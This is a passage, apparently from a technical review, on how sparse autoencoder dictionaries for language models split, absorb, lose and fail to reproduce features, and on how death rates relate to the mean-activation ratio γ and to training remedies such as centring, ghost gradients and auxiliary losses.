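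These distinctions seem to belong to the model, because the narrower features also affect its predictions differently. The feature for digits promotes a digit as the next token much less than the feature for letters does, which is correct because two neighbouring digits would normally have formed a single token. Likewise, a broad feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

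Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. On that view, the model has a definite number of features, and width only determines how finely a dictionary resolves them. But features could merge as well as split from one width to the next, so the refinement was more complicated than a branching tree.

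Templeton and colleagues found the same splitting on a much larger scale in three dictionaries they fitted to Claude 3 Sonnet. One "San Francisco" feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary became two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the 34-million-feature one. Many features in the wider dictionaries were dead, so the three had roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live features. The number of San Francisco features grew about as fast as the number of live features, as it would if the dictionary were simply dividing its capacity among topics. But this is only one example, and the wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the narrowest.

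Templeton and colleagues also tested what determines whether a concept gets its own feature. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text like that used to train the dictionary. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the widest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

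This threshold depends on the text and the dictionary, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the widest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Several features can also jointly represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City.

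### Why the sparsity penalty causes absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower features together cover the same cases as the old one. Absorption is worse because the general feature remains in the dictionary but does not activate in some of the cases it appears to cover.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors g and s. Because "short" starts with S, its activation is g + s, while other words starting with S have activation g. A dictionary can reconstruct these activations exactly in two ways.

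| Dictionary | Values on "short" | Reconstruction | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features g and s | 1 and 1 | g + s | 2λ |
| General feature g and merged feature (g + s)/√2 | 0 and √2 | √2 × (g + s)/√2 = g + s | √2λ, or about 1.41λ |

On other words starting with S, both dictionaries use g alone with the value 1, for a penalty of λ. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so the merged feature is better only because it lowers the penalty. If 10% of tokens start with S and 2% are "short", merging reduces the average penalty from 0.12λ to about 0.108λ. The dictionary still needs its general feature because "starts with S" also occurs alone, unlike two concepts that always occur together.

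An ordinary encoder can produce these values. The general feature uses ReLU((g − s) · x), which gives 1 for x = g and 0 for x = g + s. The merged feature uses ReLU(√2 s · x), which gives 0 and √2 for the same two inputs.

Training can also reach the merger gradually. If the specific feature takes over a fraction δ of g, the general feature has the value 1 − δ on "short" and the specific one has √(1 + δ²). The total falls continuously as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result without fixing the length of the decoder vectors, where the total falls from 2 to 1.

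They also produced absorption in artificial data with four underlying features. When the features occurred independently, a dictionary with four features recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the dictionary's version of the general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was active. Absorption was weaker but still present when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. TopK dictionaries can also show absorption, because merging two features frees one of the k places for another feature.

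Width matters because absorption requires a specific feature. A narrow dictionary with no feature for "short" has to represent the word with the general feature. In a wider dictionary that has a feature for "short", the general feature can stop firing on that word, which lowers its firing frequency even though the model is unchanged.

### Absorption rates for first letters

Chanin and colleagues looked for this in real models by prompting them for the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations, then found the dictionary feature that best matched each probe. Most of the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B.

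In one dictionary, a feature seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe and the model both identified the first letter correctly. The feature that did activate was one for "short". Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

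Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When Chanin and colleagues removed the feature's component along the probe direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed direction.

They defined the absorption rate as

absorption rate = words whose letter another feature has absorbed / words whose letter the probe identifies correctly

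A word counts as absorbed only if none of the main features for its letter activates and one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has a clearly larger ablation effect than any other. This test misses cases in which a main feature is weakened but still active, or in which several features share the absorption, so the true rate is probably higher. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already moved the letter information to another token.

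Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others fitted to Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and reported an absorption rate of 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK dictionary with 40 active features per token.

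First letters are an unusually severe test because each letter covers thousands of words and many common words have their own features. Features for other concepts could miss cases at a quite different rate. But if a feature can miss half the cases it appears to cover, its firing frequency is a poor measure of how often the model uses the concept.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Wider dictionaries contain both new information and finer versions of old features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) separates the two by stitching, which means adding features from a wide dictionary to a narrow one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the narrow dictionary lacked that feature's information, but if the reconstruction gets worse, the information was already there and is now counted twice.

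An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask compares two dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 features, fitted to the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They called a feature in the wider dictionary novel if its highest cosine similarity with any feature in the narrower one was at most 0.7.

| Features of the wider dictionary | Number | Adding one lowers the error | Adding one raises the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
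| Similar to an existing feature | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the narrow dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.35 and responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel features reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%. A wider dictionary therefore finds things that a narrower one misses, and splitting cannot account for all of its extra features.

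The share of novel features is much less certain. It is 43% for this pair, while Bussmann and Leask report about 35% overall. They call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues use 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Even with the threshold fixed, almost a third of the similar features lowered the error, so the two groups overlap.

The reconstruction error also showed no natural stopping point for dictionary width. On GPT-2, it fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the width doubled seven times, from 768 to 98,304 features. The last doubling still reduced it by about 6%, compared with 18% for the first. Bussmann and Leask also assembled a dictionary of about 40,000 features that had a lower error than the 98,304-feature dictionary, though it needed many more active features per token.

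### Features made of other features

Some features in the wider dictionaries closely matched several features in a narrower one, which suggests that these wider-dictionary features were combinations. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can list the six colours and shapes separately and use two features for a blue square, or list all nine combinations and use one. With ten colours and ten shapes, it would need 20 separate features or 100 combinations. The sparsity penalty favours listing the combinations, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

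To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and represented each of the 49,152 directions as a sum of about four of its features. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E.

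GPT-4o-mini matched a feature to the descriptions of its parts 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options. The meta-SAE's features also resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar size fitted directly to the model's activations, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Many features in the wide dictionary therefore seem to be partly composed of simpler ones.

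Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features and recommend choosing the width that suits the task. The model might still have a definite number of features that a different method could find.

Instead of relying on raw counts, *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) suggests choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations, which penalises both large dictionaries and many active features. This gives a rule for when splitting has gone too far, but it requires training many dictionaries, and the model may not use the shortest description.

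*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses entropy, which depends on how evenly activity is spread over features. Four equally active features have an entropy of 2 bits, so the effective number of features is 2² = 4. If one of them splits into two equal halves, the raw count rises to 5 and the effective number to about 4.8. A rarely active feature would add much less, so entropy reduces the influence of very narrow features but does not remove the effect of splitting.

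### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the training loss to protect general features. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 features into five nested ones, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. Each had to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss added up their errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂(first 2,048)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first 6,144)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(all 65,536)‖²

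They also added a small term to reduce dead features. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general feature g. If g is active on "short", this dictionary reconstructs g but misses s, for a squared error of 1. If absorption has made g inactive, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and the squared error is 2. Absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.59λ, or 0.12 with λ = 0.2, but it now raises the reconstruction error by 1.

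The results on Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active features per token, fit this reasoning.

| Measure | Standard BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The model and layer were the same, so the tenfold difference in absorption came from how the dictionaries were trained. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most quality scores improved or held steady for nested dictionaries but often got worse for other types. The nested dictionaries took about 50% longer to train.

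*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared nested and ordinary dictionaries on artificial activations with 16,384 known underlying features, many of them arranged in hierarchies. Each dictionary had 4,096 features, assuming that dictionaries for language models also have fewer features than the models themselves. The nested type recovered the underlying features best, but its average F1 score peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a dictionary this narrow reduces its error by mixing several underlying features into one. If so, a narrow dictionary does not reliably summarise the idealised set of features that Bricken and colleagues imagined.

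*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports that nesting does not fully remove these problems. The method makes general features more dependable, but it does not establish how many features the model has, because researchers still choose the total width and the size of each nested part.

### Curved families of features

Scaling becomes harder to interpret if the model's units are not single directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers curved families, in which a concept varies continuously within a space of several dimensions. For example, a dictionary can cover a circle with two or three features, or with dozens that each respond to a short arc. Using dozens reduces the loss slightly, although the model still has only one circle.

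One mathematical model treats training a dictionary as dividing the dictionary's N features among underlying features that occur with different frequencies. If each underlying feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, the best dictionary covers the N most common ones, which agrees with the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. Every increase in width would then find new underlying features.

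Curved families change the result. Suppose the i-th most common underlying feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each family falls as n^−β when it receives n dictionary features. If β is larger than α, the number of underlying features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many underlying features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case with one very common curved family and otherwise simple features. A dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million underlying ones, because most of the dictionary's features went to the curved family.

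They leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, and their experiments give some reason to doubt it. When the points in a family varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Dense covering should also produce many features with almost identical directions, but few features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined had such close neighbours, and the closest pairs they inspected in one dictionary each included a dead feature. Extreme waste therefore seems unlikely in those dictionaries, but a feature count can still be wrong by a smaller factor, since even a well-behaved family may receive several features.

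### Comparing checkpoints at a fixed width

If the dictionary's width and the text stay the same, dictionaries trained on later checkpoints can't hold more features. The total number of live features is then uninformative, because it is just the width minus the number of dead features. Only how the features are divided among topics can change.

That division can still mislead, because a topic may gain features when its activations grow larger or when another topic needs fewer. Absorption could also distort a feature's history. If a model formed a separate representation of "short" midway through training, a general feature for S could stop activating on that word. The general feature would then appear to weaken even though the model still used it.

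The features found also depend on which checkpoints the dictionary is fitted to. He and colleagues lost the early-fading features when they refitted the dictionary without the first checkpoints. The refitting caused this loss, because 25.4% of the features still faded early when they kept the original dictionary and simply ignored its histories before step 256.

Some changes in features are hard to explain by dictionary width alone. *Crosscoding Through Time* used one shared dictionary to compare a model after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. Among the 100 features with the largest effects on a grammar task, the annotations shifted from particular tokens towards more abstract grammatical roles. Spare capacity usually makes features narrower, so a shift towards broader ones suggests that the model changed. However, this result covers only features selected for their effects, not the whole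 dictionary.

A claim that a model distinguishes letters from digits in base64 can still hold when the dictionary's width changes, provided the two features have different effects on the model's output. A claim that a topic became more detailed between two checkpoints can also hold, if it is true at several widths. But a claim that the model has eleven San Francisco features, or that a fixed percentage of features are new rather than split, cannot hold across widths.

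To tell whether features split because the model has learned more detail or because the dictionary has spare capacity, researchers could fit dictionaries of several widths to each checkpoint and count the features for one topic. These invented counts show what they might find.

| Interpretation | Early checkpoint, widths 4,096 / 16,384 / 65,536 | Late checkpoint, same widths |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 1 / 3 / 9 | 1 / 3 / 9 |
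| Growing detail | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Unclear | 1 / 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 / 8 |

In the second row, the late checkpoint's count stops rising at three, which suggests the model makes three distinctions it did not make before. In the third row, the late checkpoint has more features at every width, but the count does not level off, so stronger activations could explain the difference.

Researchers could then test whether the model uses the distinctions by replacing the directions of the three late features with their average and measuring how much the output worsens. If the model relies on the differences between them, the loss should rise on text about that topic. The same replacement along those directions at the early checkpoint should have little effect.

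Researchers could use the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso to test how reliable the counts are. They can hold the number of underlying features fixed, vary the features' strengths and correlations, and measure how much the counts change. They can then add underlying features and check whether the counts rise by more than that amount.

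## Whether dead features signal a fault in the model

A high share of dead features may indicate a fault in the model, but it may also come from a badly trained dictionary. If the model's own training went wrong, it may have too little structure to use all the dictionary's features. If the dictionary trained badly, many of its features may never have become active even though the model had more for them to represent.

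The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that dead features come from a fault in dictionary training rather than in the model. Templeton and colleagues fitted all three to the same layer, so a change in the model cannot explain why the share of dead features rose from 2% to 35% and then 65% as the dictionaries got wider. The share could also have risen because the layer had a fixed number of features to find, but then the number of live features should have levelled off, and it kept growing. The widest dictionary had over four times as many live features as the middle one, so the middle one still had more to learn when it left a third of its features unused. Some of the widest dictionary's extra features were finer versions of existing ones, but the middle dictionary could have used its dead features for those too.

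Templeton and colleagues expected better training to lower the rate of dead features. Anthropic had reported a rate below 1%, by the same ten-million-token definition, in an earlier account of the training recipe they used.

Artificial data give a cleaner test because the amount of structure is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial activations with four underlying features for every feature in the dictionary, so a shortage of structure cannot explain any dead features. Their nested dictionaries still performed worse when few features could be active at once, apparently because some features had died.

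### Why a dead feature stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when the weight changes. Suppose a feature's encoder produces −3 on some token, which ReLU turns into 0. If a small change to the encoder raises −3 to −2.9, ReLU still returns 0 and the loss stays the same. Changing the decoder direction has no effect either, because the reconstruction contains 0 times that direction. If this happens on every token, the feature's own encoder and decoder weights never receive a gradient. TopK does the same to a feature whose values are positive but never among the k largest.

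A dead feature can therefore revive only if something else in the dictionary changes or the researcher adds a remedy to the training procedure. This explains why features stay dead, but not why many more die in some models than in others.

### Large mean activations

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou compared TopK dictionaries across language, image, protein and DNA models. With identical settings, almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The type of model does not fully explain the difference, since within ESM3, a protein model, the rate fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

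Simon and colleagues found that in the worst cases most features were dead before the first weight update, because a few coordinates of the activation vector each had nearly the same large value on every token. They had first suspected that unusual activations gradually disrupted the dictionary's training.

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature whose encoder weight for the large coordinate is 0.01 receives about +10 from it on every token, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 receives about −10. If each encoder vector has length 1, the other coordinates typically change the total by only about 1, so the first feature is active on every token and the second is never active.

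The same reasoning works for any activations. Let μ be the mean activation vector and e the feature's row of the encoder. The biases start at zero, so the feature's value before ReLU or TopK is

e · x = e · μ + e · (x − μ)

The first term is the shift, which is the same for every token. The second is the signal, which depends on the token. Simon and colleagues compare their typical sizes with the ratio

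γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If three coordinates have means of 10, 0 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 2, then ‖μ‖ is 10, ‖σ‖ is 3 and γ is about 3.3.

### Two formulas for the initial death rate

Before training, each encoder row is a random direction of length 1. In d dimensions, the shifts of different features are then roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. A feature's signal varies over tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. Over 100,000 tokens, the largest signal will be about C = 4.26 standard deviations, the level that a normal variable exceeds once in 100,000 draws. ReLU keeps a feature silent on all of them if even this signal cannot make up for a negative shift:

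e · μ < −C‖σ‖/√d

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of the shifts removes √d and gives the expected share of such features:

share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

TopK sets a higher bar. When γ is large, almost the same k features have the largest values on every token, so any other feature has to reach roughly the k-th largest shift. In a dictionary of width m, that bar lies t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m) standard deviations above the average shift. A feature needs its largest signal to close the gap, so

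share dead by TopK = Φ(t − C/γ)

This share includes the features that ReLU already silences. With k = 64 and a width of 8,192, t is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.852, so the formulas give Φ(−0.852), or about 20%, and Φ(1.568), or about 94%.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK, including those dead by ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Extremely large | 50% | 99.2% |

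In the extreme case, the half of the features that have negative shifts never activate under ReLU, and TopK activates the same 64 features on every token.

Neither formula includes the number of underlying features. Two models whose activations have the same γ could therefore have the same initial death rate, even if one has learned much more than the other.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models. The rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for deaths by TopK, where 1 would mean that the layers have the same order when ranked by either quantity. The correlation was 1 on artificial activations, where they could set γ directly.

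The match on real activations depends on how researchers measure γ. Simon and colleagues first rescale every token's activation to the same length, because a few very long activations inflate σ and hide a large mean. Without this step, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61. The ReLU formula also predicts somewhat too many dead features when activations have occasional extreme values. In one ESM3 layer, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations instead of about 4.3, which is enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

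### How training revives features

These correlations describe untrained dictionaries, but published death rates normally come from trained ones, and training revives some features. To find out how, Simon and colleagues used artificial activations with γ = 20 and tracked the two kinds of death separately.

Features that were dead only because others outranked them in the TopK selection revived within about 200,000 training steps. At first, the features aligned with the mean have the largest values on every token, and they learn to reconstruct the mean. Their values then fall, which lets other features into the top k.

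Features that ReLU had silenced took much longer to revive. They revive only when the dictionary's constant vector c, which the encoder subtracts from every activation, moves towards μ and removes the shift. When Simon and colleagues froze c, these features stayed dead for the whole run. Even when trained, c moves slowly. With γ at 5 or below, it covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps. But when γ was 30 or above, it had covered only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

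Reviving one group of features can also kill some of the dominant features, whose values fall below zero, making them dead by ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals, so the death rate can stay nearly flat even when many features die and revive.

The final death rate also depends on the absolute length of the mean activation, which γ doesn't measure. AlphaFold3 and the ninth layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of features dead. But the mean was about 80,000 units long in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3, so c had to move much further for AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 83% of features were dead for ESM3 and 98% for AlphaFold3 (higher than in the comparison with GPT-2). Multiplying all activations by a constant lengthens the mean without changing γ, so two models that differ only in the scale of their activations could end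 up with different death rates.

### Subtracting the mean

If the shift causes these deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues removed it by setting c to the centre of the activations before training began. The initial death rate fell from 83% to almost zero for ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. In a middle layer of ESM3, an ordinary dictionary ended training with about 75% of its features dead, while the centred dictionary had almost no dead features throughout training.

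The revived features also captured structure that the ordinary dictionaries had missed. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature in that layer. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of them, while an ordinary one with 8,192 features captured 73. The model did represent these concepts, so the high death rate was a fault of the dictionary.

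The number of dead features also depends on which centre is subtracted from the activations. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with extreme activations pull the average away from the typical activation. Such tokens barely move the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. On one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 35% of features were dead without centring, 88% after subtracting the average, and none after subtracting the geometric median.

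Centring was not enough for Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. It reduced the initial death rate from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of features were still dead after training. The activations in this layer have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions contain 99% of their variance. Features that point along those few directions have the largest values on almost every token, so the rest never reach the top k. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance, reduced the initial death rate to zero.

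Evo1 is the closest case to a shortage of structure, since its activations vary along very few directions. Whitening does not show whether the model contains more structure, because it also magnifies directions that may contain little except noise. The low variety could help diagnose a fault, since Dohare and colleagues found a similar narrowing of activity in networks that were losing their ability to learn. But researchers can measure this variety without a dictionary. Simon and colleagues use the effective rank, which is 4 if four directions have equal variance and the others have none. Centring left many dead features in layers whose effective rank was below about 2% of the number of dimensions.

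### Remedies in the training procedure

Centring removes a cause of dead features. Most other remedies try to give dead features a gradient or reinitialise them, and they can greatly change the death rate without any change to the model.

The earliest, resampling, periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. It did not solve the problem at scale. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that very large dictionaries could still have more than half their features dead, and proposed ghost gradients instead. This method adds a second loss in four steps:

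1. Select the features that have been silent for at least 2 million tokens.
2. Compute their values with an exponential function in place of ReLU, so that even a negative input gives a positive value and a gradient.
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of the dictionary's current reconstruction error.
4. Penalise the squared distance between that output and the error, scaled to match the ordinary reconstruction loss.

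With ghost gradients, dead features move towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Anthropic often got dictionaries with no dead features this way, using about twice the computation. But it later reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online research journal, that ghost gradients had helped greatly with one-layer models and made little difference to larger ones in early tests. The original code also had a bug that treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the loss worse.

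Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients do not fix feature deaths caused by a large mean. They suspect the exponential in ghost gradients is too small to help when a feature's input is far below zero. For an input of −10, for example, it is only about 0.00005.

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss also trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error, but uses only the dead features with the largest values. They combined it with an encoder that starts as a copy of the decoder. Without any remedy, up to 90% of features died in their tests. With both, only 7% were dead in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was fitted to GPT-4.

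*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, tests the auxiliary loss on a single set of activations, embeddings from Google's Gemini that each summarise a text as a vector. In its dictionaries of 9,216 features, adding the auxiliary loss at k = 64 reduced the share of dead features from 29% to 0.4%. Raising k to 256 without that loss reduced it to 4%. Either setting could therefore greatly change how much structure the same embeddings appear to have.

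The auxiliary loss still applies ReLU, however, so it gives no gradient to features whose values are always negative. Simon and colleagues found that it helps mainly by keeping other features from falling below zero during training. This works at moderate γ, but when γ was 30 or above, most of the dead features had been dead from the start.

By 2025, Anthropic was using two further measures against dead features. One is a small penalty on inactive features, which gives them a gradient on every token. The other sets each feature's starting bias so that it is active on a share of the data equal to 10,000 divided by the dictionary's width. In a dictionary of a million features, each one starts out active on 1% of the data.

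*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead constrains how each feature's encoder row e relates to its decoder direction d. If an activation consists only of one feature at strength 3, then x = 3d and the encoder returns 3(e · d), ignoring biases, which equals 3 only if e · d = 1. In ordinary dictionaries, this product is close to 1 for many features but close to 0 for a large group, most of which cannot be interpreted.

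Their method fixes the product at 1 by training a free vector z and computing the encoder row from it:

e = z + αd, where α = (1 − z · d)/‖d‖²

With d = (1, 0) and z = (0.2, 0.5), α is 0.8 and e is (1, 0.5), so e · d = 1 as required. In dictionaries of about 4,000 features for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the constraint reduced the share of dead features from roughly 20% to almost zero without an auxiliary loss. The constraint alone does not guarantee that a feature is active, since a large negative bias could still keep it from activating. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental, and it covers only two models, neither of which is among those with very high death rates.

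With such remedies, dictionaries for language models now routinely have few dead features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, trained with an auxiliary loss and without the most extreme activations. Almost all of them had a negligible number of dead features. When the count is near zero in every layer, researchers cannot use it to identify which layers or models trained badly.

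### Death rates and γ as signs of a fault

The death rate carries some information about the model, since it tracks γ closely when the dictionary's settings are fixed and no remedy interferes. But measuring it requires training a dictionary, and the result depends on width, sparsity level, learning rate and the choice of remedy as well as on γ and the effective rank. Researchers can calculate γ and the effective rank directly from a single batch of activations. The dictionary-free view is stronger here because these direct measurements take less compute and also indicate why features die.

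A high γ is not a fault in itself. AlphaFold3 has one of the highest death rates in the study by Simon and colleagues, yet it is highly successful. They also cite evidence that coordinates with large constant values help stabilise training. It is still unknown why γ differs so much between models, so a high value may reflect the architecture or the type of data.

A change in γ during one training run might be more informative, because the architecture and usually the type of data stay the same. But Simon and colleagues measured only finished models, and there is no known study of dictionary death rates across pretraining checkpoints.

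*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) comes closest to addressing this question, although it counts the model's own neurons rather than learned features. The paper trains language models with an L1 penalty on their MLP activations to make them run faster, and counts a neuron as dead if it never activates during a training step of about a million tokens. At the recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were dead, and stronger penalties produced more. The counts settled after about 1,000 steps. The penalty largely caused these deaths, so they do not show whether a count of dead units would reveal an unintended fault.

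To test death rates as a warning sign, researchers could measure γ, the length of the mean and the effective rank at every checkpoint, and fit dictionaries with and without centring. If γ rose from 3 to 5, the TopK formula would predict an increase in initial deaths from 84% to 94%, even if the model had lost nothing. If the death rate still rose in centred dictionaries, at a fixed width and sparsity level and across several seeds, the mean would be a less likely explanation. If the effective rank had not fallen either, the death rate might reflect a change that the simpler measurements miss. Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison on runs with a known fault, such as loss of plasticity, and check whether the death rate rises before performance falls.

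## Whether the same features return in another run or another model

Even a live feature can be an accident of how the dictionary trained. If the feature reappears when researchers retrain the dictionary from another random seed, they can look for it in a second model. Finding it there would suggest that training on text tends to produce it, and a training run that lacked the usual features might then deserve a closer look. But if a quarter of a dictionary's features fail to reappear when only its seed changes, then failing to find a quarter of them in a second model is no evidence that the models differ.

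### Retraining the dictionary from another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose used different random seeds to fit dictionaries of about 131,000 features to an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The features also depended on the seed in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

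Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues turned this into a number for each feature in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. They then took one dictionary as the anchor and searched the other 95 for each of its features, using the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i is

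pᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a match for feature i) / 95

The average probability was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks, a large one near 1 and a small one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95, which requires at least 91 matches, and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which allows up to four. About half the features were stable and 8–10% were unstable. The remaining 40% or so must have averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.7 to bring the overall average to 0.75.

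### How 30% and 75% can both be right

An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that, on average, 75% of the anchor's features have a match in any one other dictionary, because both figures count the same matches. The two studies therefore measured similar quantities under different conditions.

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule, pairing features one to one and checking whether the encoder and the decoder gave a feature the same partner. The one-to-one pairing probably matters little, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried it and got almost the same set of matched features. Checking the encoder could matter more, because two features can add the same direction to the reconstruction but be active on different tokens. The Llama dictionaries were also eight times as wide and came from a much larger model and a different kind of layer. It is unclear how much each difference contributes.

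The effect of width alone is inconsistent. In layer 7 of GPT-2, quadrupling the width lowered the stable share only from 45% to 43%. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the same change raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%.

The percentage of features that count as shared or stable also depends on the number of seeds. Suppose a feature has an 80% chance of reappearing in any other dictionary. That is its chance of counting as shared when two dictionaries are compared. If it has to appear in both of two other dictionaries, the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With 95 other dictionaries and a cut-off of 0.95, it would almost never count as stable. These percentages therefore mean little without the number of dictionaries and the matching rule.

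### What unstable features contribute

Unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen stable and unstable features in separate tests, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable features had only a modest effect on the variance explained and on next-token prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. The difference in firing frequency cannot explain this, since four unstable features have more activations in total than one stable feature.

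Stable and unstable features also tend to represent different things. Automatically written explanations of unstable features often referred to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while those of stable features more often referred to phrases or the role of a word, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 features. Researchers who drop unstable features before comparing two checkpoints will therefore lose many spelling features, and might miss a real change in how the model represents spelling.

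### The same subspace described by different features

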